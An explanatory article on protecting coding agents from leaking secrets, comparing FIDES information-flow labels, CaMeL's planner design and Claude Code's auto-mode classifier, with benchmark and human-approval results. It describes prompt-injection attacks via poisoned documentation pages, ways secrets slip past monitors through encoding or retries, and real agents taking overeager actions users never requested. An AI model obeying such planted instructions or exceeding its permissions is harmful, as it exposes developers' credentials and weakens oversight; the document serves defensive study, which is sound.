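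A dedicated tool can limit how much of a request the agent controls. If the Larkbox tool accepts only a six-digit file number, adds the rest of the address itself and always uses the developer's key, the agent can choose only the number. Eight such requests could in principle encode the random part of a Larkbox key, but they all go to Larkbox under the developer's account, where an outside attacker can't read them.

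## Judging a request by what the agent has read and been asked to do

Checks on addresses are less useful once an agent has a shell and has to build its own requests. A monitor can also use the history of the session. It can record where each piece of data came from and stop private data from going to the wrong recipient, or it can use a second language model to check whether a request fits the user's instructions.

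### Labels that stay with the data

Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, labels every piece of data and works out the label of anything derived from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to agents in a system called FIDES.

Each FIDES label has an integrity part, which records whether the data came from a trusted source, and a confidentiality part, which lists who may read the data. In the Larkbox example, the key is trusted because it comes from the developer's own machine, and its permitted readers are the developer and Larkbox. The documentation page is public but untrusted, since an outsider may have written part of it.

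If the agent combines data *x* and *y*, only those who may read both may read the result:

readers(*x* and *y* combined) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

The result is trusted only if both parts are trusted. A command that contains the key and a field name from the documentation page is therefore untrusted, and only the developer and Larkbox may read it.

Costa and colleagues describe two rules for checking a tool call. The first, which might be called the trusted-context rule, allows an action with consequences only if no untrusted data influenced it. The second, the permitted-reader rule, allows a call to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read that data. It allows the authorised call, because `api.example.com` belongs to Larkbox, and refuses the leak to `files.example.net`.

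Both rules apply regardless of what the data look like. An encoded key, a quarter of a key and a paraphrased memo all derive from a private original, so each inherits the original's label. The sentence "Fernhill deal due in spring" passed the parameter and content tests, but the permitted-reader rule would block it if the memo is labelled correctly and the system knows that the sentence came from the memo.

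### Why a model's output inherits every label

A monitor can trace which inputs went into each output of an ordinary program, but not of a language model, because any word of the model's answer may depend on anything in its context, the text it receives as input. To be safe, FIDES assumes that the answer depends on the whole context and gives it the combined label of every message there.

Suppose the agent has read the documentation page and then the key. Everything it writes after that counts as untrusted, and only the developer and Larkbox may receive it. The table shows what happens to the agent's next request if the operator treats every web request as an action with consequences.

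| Next request | Trusted-context rule | Permitted-reader rule |
|---|---|---|
| Another documentation page | Refused | Refused |
| Upload to Larkbox with the developer's key | Refused | Allowed |
| The key, sent to `files.example.net` | Refused | Refused |

Refusing the documentation page is a false alarm, since its address contains nothing private. The permitted-reader rule would have allowed the same request before the agent read the key. The problem gets worse in long sessions because each private file the agent reads can shorten the list of permitted readers, and nothing lengthens it again. Costa and colleagues mention a possible improvement from an earlier paper that several of them co-wrote. This method finds the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those messages alone, so the new answer can have a less restrictive label.

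The shell is a further problem for coding agents because, in FIDES, a tool's result also inherits the labels of everything the tool may read. This works well for a tool that reads one mailbox, but a shell command can usually read any file the developer can, so its output would be labeled private even if it only printed the date. The operator would have to restrict each command to particular files, or the labels would soon block most web requests.

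### CaMeL and the Larkbox task

One way to keep untrusted material out of a model's context is the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads web pages and e-mails but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by variable name and never reads them.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, builds on this pattern. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program, records which variables derive from which others, and checks each tool call against a security policy. For the Larkbox task, part of the program might look like this:

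```
page  = fetch("https://docs.example.com/v2/uploads")
field = ask_quarantined("Which form field holds the file?", page)
upload("https://api.example.com/v2/files", LARKBOX_KEY, field, "test.txt")
```

The page may contain a hidden instruction to send the key elsewhere, but the privileged model never reads that instruction, and the program is already complete when the page arrives. The quarantined model may obey the instruction, but the most it can do is return a wrong field name. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), untrusted data can influence which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a new one.

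A fixed program can still send secrets to an attacker if the data it uses can determine the recipient. Suppose the developer hasn't given an upload address, so the program asks the quarantined model to find one on the page. A poisoned page can supply `files.example.net`, and the program will send the key there without any change to its steps. The CaMeL paper identifies this weakness in Willison's original pattern. CaMeL's interpreter tracks that the address came from an untrusted page, so its policy can refuse the upload or ask the developer. But it would do the same for the genuine Larkbox address unless someone had already listed it as trusted.

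Someone has to write these policies and keep them up to date. Willison calls CaMeL the first mitigation he has seen that claims strong guarantees, but he is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

Programming is also hard to plan in advance. If Larkbox returns an error, the agent has to read the message before it can decide what to change, and CaMeL's privileged model isn't allowed to read it. The program can include branches for some errors, but not for the unforeseen ones that make up most of debugging.

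### What FIDES does differently

FIDES plans one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The model can also open the variable, but the current context then takes on the variable's label.

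FIDES can also limit a quarantined model to certain kinds of answer. If the agent needs to know whether Larkbox accepts files over 10 MB, FIDES can require a yes or no. A poisoned page can make that answer false, but one bit is too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may let the main model read it. A similar exception for private data would be riskier, because 143 yes-or-no answers can encode the random part of the Larkbox key.

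With the page and the key both in variables, the agent's context remains trusted and public, so both rules allow it to fetch another documentation page from an address the developer supplied and to upload the test file. The rules differ if the agent decides by itself to try a rejected key on a website that offers to check keys. The permitted-reader rule refuses this, but the trusted-context rule allows the leak if the operator trusts Larkbox's error messages, because nothing untrusted influenced the decision.

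This matters because some versions of the system let data out if a call satisfies either rule. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use such a policy in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. It is a sensible choice against prompt injection, but they say their rules can't protect against all of a model's own mistakes. An operator worried about overeager agents should require the permitted-reader rule in every case.

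The FIDES guarantee covers the data in a call but not the agent's choice of calls. An observer who sees which pages the agent requests may still learn something from the sequence, as in the example of the 36 permitted addresses. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee that would cover such leaks, but concluded that it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

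### The cost in completed tasks

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging in which some of the material contains hidden instructions. Costa and colleagues ran its 97 ordinary tasks with GPT-4o. They also tested each agent under attack and checked by hand which attacks succeeded.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
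|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no rules | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
| Plain agent with labels and rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
| FIDES without rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 61% |
| FIDES with rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

The completion rates are for tasks without an attack. The rules stopped every attack with or without FIDES's variables, so the benefit of the variables is that the agent can complete more tasks under the rules. Even with them, the average completion rate still fell from 84% to 50%. The gap narrowed with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1. When both agents used o1 and the rules were off, FIDES completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than the plain agent.

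The zero in the table is less impressive than it looks, because the labels were certain to cover every place where an attack could appear. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This fairly tests whether the rules work when the labels are right, but an operator has to label data without a list of future attacks.

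Many of the failures were an intended result of the trusted-context rule. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the rule forbids. A developer who tells an agent to "follow the setup guide on this page" gives it the same kind of task.

Results for CaMeL vary more. *SecureClaw* (2026) describes a competing system and compares it with CaMeL's released code, run through an adapter. It reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks while keeping "comparable task performance". The results may differ partly because the policy checks were on in some tests and off in others. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning the checks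 on halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed.

The two designs also differ in how many tokens they use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent used. The FIDES version added 29.6 times as many because it resends the whole history to the planning model at every step.

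### Turning refusals into questions

When the system refuses a call, it can ask the user instead of ending the task. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because the label systems had to work without the user's help, while the plain agent could take any action, including many that real products would ask the user about.

Prudentia's developers counted how many approvals each agent needed on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a plain agent that asked before every action with consequences needed about 48 approvals in total across the tasks it completed. Adding labels, and asking only when a call broke a rule, reduced this to 32, and FIDES reduced it to 19. The share of tasks completed without any approval rose from 24% for the plain agent to 50% for FIDES. It reached 59% for Prudentia, which tells the planning model about the labels and rules so that the model can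 avoid breaking the rules.

Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data. If an e-mail lists ten jobs, the user can declare the e-mail trustworthy once instead of approving ten separate actions. The developer could likewise endorse the Larkbox documentation page. This saves time, but if the developer misses a hidden instruction in the page, the endorsement removes the protection against it.

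All of these counts assume that the user approves harmless actions and rejects attacks. Measurements of how people respond to permission prompts suggest that this is far too optimistic.

### Where the tracking stops

A guarantee about labelled data applies only as far as the system tracks that data. Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking, both within its restricted Python and in the ordinary code around the interpreter. They built an agent on an interpreter with machine-checked security proofs. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks.

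Labels can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that text that one CaMeL agent treats as untrusted can reach a second agent as part of its instructions, so protecting each agent doesn't protect the group. Their method sends data separately from instructions and keeps the labels attached. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the new method. Agents completed fewer tasks with the new method, though the drop was smaller with stronger models.

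Microsoft has added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, so developers can use labels without writing their own tracking system. They still have to decide which data are private and which sources to trust.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Asking a second model whether an action is acceptable requires no labels. Anthropic's two-stage monitor for Claude Code, which the company calls a classifier, works this way. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview on 24 March, and it became available to all users on 10 July.

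In Anthropic's auto mode, file searches, file reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier. Shell commands and web fetches normally go to the classifier, but the user's own permission rules apply first. Auto mode sets aside rules that would let the agent run any code, such as blanket approval of Python. Anthropic's examples of such rules don't include curl, so a developer who has approved curl by name may be exempting the command that most needs checking.

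Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but it also tested other combinations. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made the classifier miss more overeager actions, perhaps because the longer text was harder to process and the agent's explanations influenced the decision. Removing the user's messages produced the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

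A fixed set of instructions tells the classifier to compare the action with a list of block rules, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. By default, it trusts only the code repository in which the agent is working, and users can add their own domains and services. The default list has more than twenty block rules. Those most relevant to exfiltration prohibit:

- sending internal data outside the organisation
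- searching stores of credentials for tokens that might work
- sending data to a service the user never specified

The exceptions cover routine actions such as installing packages that the project already lists and using credentials in standard ways. The instructions also tell the classifier to judge an action by its real effect. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script's contents, which a process log may not record.

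In the Larkbox example, the classifier should allow the documentation fetch and the authorised call. It should block the leak because the developer never mentioned `files.example.net`. Its task is harder if the developer mentioned Larkbox by name but gave no address. The classifier isn't given the documentation page, so it has to guess whether `api.example.com` belongs to Larkbox. It also can't reliably recognise an upload to an attacker's Larkbox account, since the developer did ask for uploads to Larkbox.

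### How often the classifier is wrong

The quick first stage outputs only yes or no, while the second reasons before giving an answer. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

| Test set | What the rate measures | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
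| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Attempts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reverses about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. It also wrongly reverses about 4% of the correct blocks on synthetic exfiltration and about 11% of those on overeager actions. According to Anthropic, the classifier usually recognises the danger in the actions it misses but wrongly concludes that the user consented. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the change's history. The classifier may make the same mistake when an agent leaks data while trying to help, because the agent's action resembles something the user requested.

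The miss rate for overeager actions is very uncertain, since nine misses in 52 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% can't come from a single run, because three misses would be 5.8% and four 7.7%, so it may be an average over several runs. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The sample therefore leaves out actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

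The synthetic set includes web requests that send sensitive data, credentials written into URLs, and code sent to untrusted repositories, many of them disguised. It resembles the Larkbox leak more closely than the other two sets do, but its examples are invented. In a test by researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich, described on besthub.dev, the classifier also missed far more of the dangerous actions than Anthropic had reported.

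The false positive rate of 0.4% may depend on which calls Anthropic counted. If the 10,000 calls include file reads and other actions that never reach the classifier, the rate for shell commands and web requests is higher. Even at 0.4%, nearly all alarms would be false if real attempts were rare. But the classifier sends each refusal to the agent with a reason, so after most false alarms the agent only has to retry.

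Retries also give a manipulated agent more chances. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 16% of the time. The classifier would probably make the same decision about similar requests, so the true figure may be lower. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

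### Do people do better?

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March article, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they seem to examine some requests more closely than others. A quarter of interactive sessions also start with permission checks turned off.

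To measure directly how much attention people pay to permission prompts, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

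| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester allowed it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have caught 89.6%, so adding an average tester to auto mode would have made almost no difference. The testers also became less careful over time, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

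This is good evidence that people stop reading permission prompts, but the study's conditions probably made the testers less careful than developers at work. They worked in an environment set up for the study, so a mistake couldn't damage their own code or expose their own passwords. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and may have concentrated on finishing the coding task. The study also measured only dangerous commands, so it doesn't compare how often people and auto mode block harmless ones. Anthropic also doesn't report separate results for exfiltration.

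Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode, the agent took a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The human results weaken the case for any system that relies on human approval, including the label systems. If a label rule lets the developer approve a leak it would otherwise block, the guarantee fails when the developer approves without reading. Asking less often should help, since the testers were most attentive early in a session, but even then they missed about five out of six dangerous commands.

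### Stronger attacks and a comparison with Codex

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks, including attempts to steal data, into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again on others that Anthropic had never received. The improved version caught about half of the attacks the earlier one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying, before the August article appeared, that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". A 7% miss rate is a good result on attacks designed to find weaknesses, but it doesn't support Wu's claim.

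OpenAI's Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access and no review.

The Codex result is more informative about automatic review, because Auto-review reduced the number of successful attacks from 137 to 42. Even without auto mode, attacks on the Claude models had an average success rate of only 0.09%, so the test could barely measure what auto mode adds. Both companies' agents used a browser connection built for the test, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

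### Rules or judgement?

Label rules have a clear advantage over classifiers against an attacker who can keep trying. If the key has the right label and the system tracks every copy, rewording the hidden instruction doesn't change the result. With a classifier, the attacker may eventually find a request that it classifies as reasonable.

The classifier is more useful when nobody has prepared the labels. Suppose the agent finds an old customer list on the developer's machine and starts to upload it. If the list has no label and the system treats unlabelled data as public, the label rules allow the upload. A classifier may still flag it, because a customer list has nothing to do with the task of adding file uploads to a program. The operator could treat every unlabelled file as private instead, but the system would then refuse the agent's requests much more often.

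The drawbacks differ in the same way. In the tests with GPT-4o, FIDES with rules completed about half of the tasks, while auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in Anthropic's own traffic. The figures measure different things on different work, but they help explain why a company selling a coding agent would choose a classifier.

Auto mode has since gained some fixed rules of its own. Before the agent sends code to a repository, Claude Code checks whether the repository is public, private or trusted and passes the result to the classifier. Anthropic has also put exfiltration in a category that the classifier should never approve, even if the user requests it. A user who wants to send code or secrets to an outside service has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This rule prevents mistakes about whether the user consented, but the classifier still decides what counts as exfiltration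 and can misjudge what an action does.

The best approach for a coding agent seems to be strict rules for the few secrets that would do the most damage if leaked, and a classifier for everything else. The developer can list Larkbox as the only permitted recipient of the Larkbox key without labelling every file on the machine. The rule should name the developer's Larkbox account as well as the host, because a classifier is unlikely to recognise an upload to an attacker's account on the same host.
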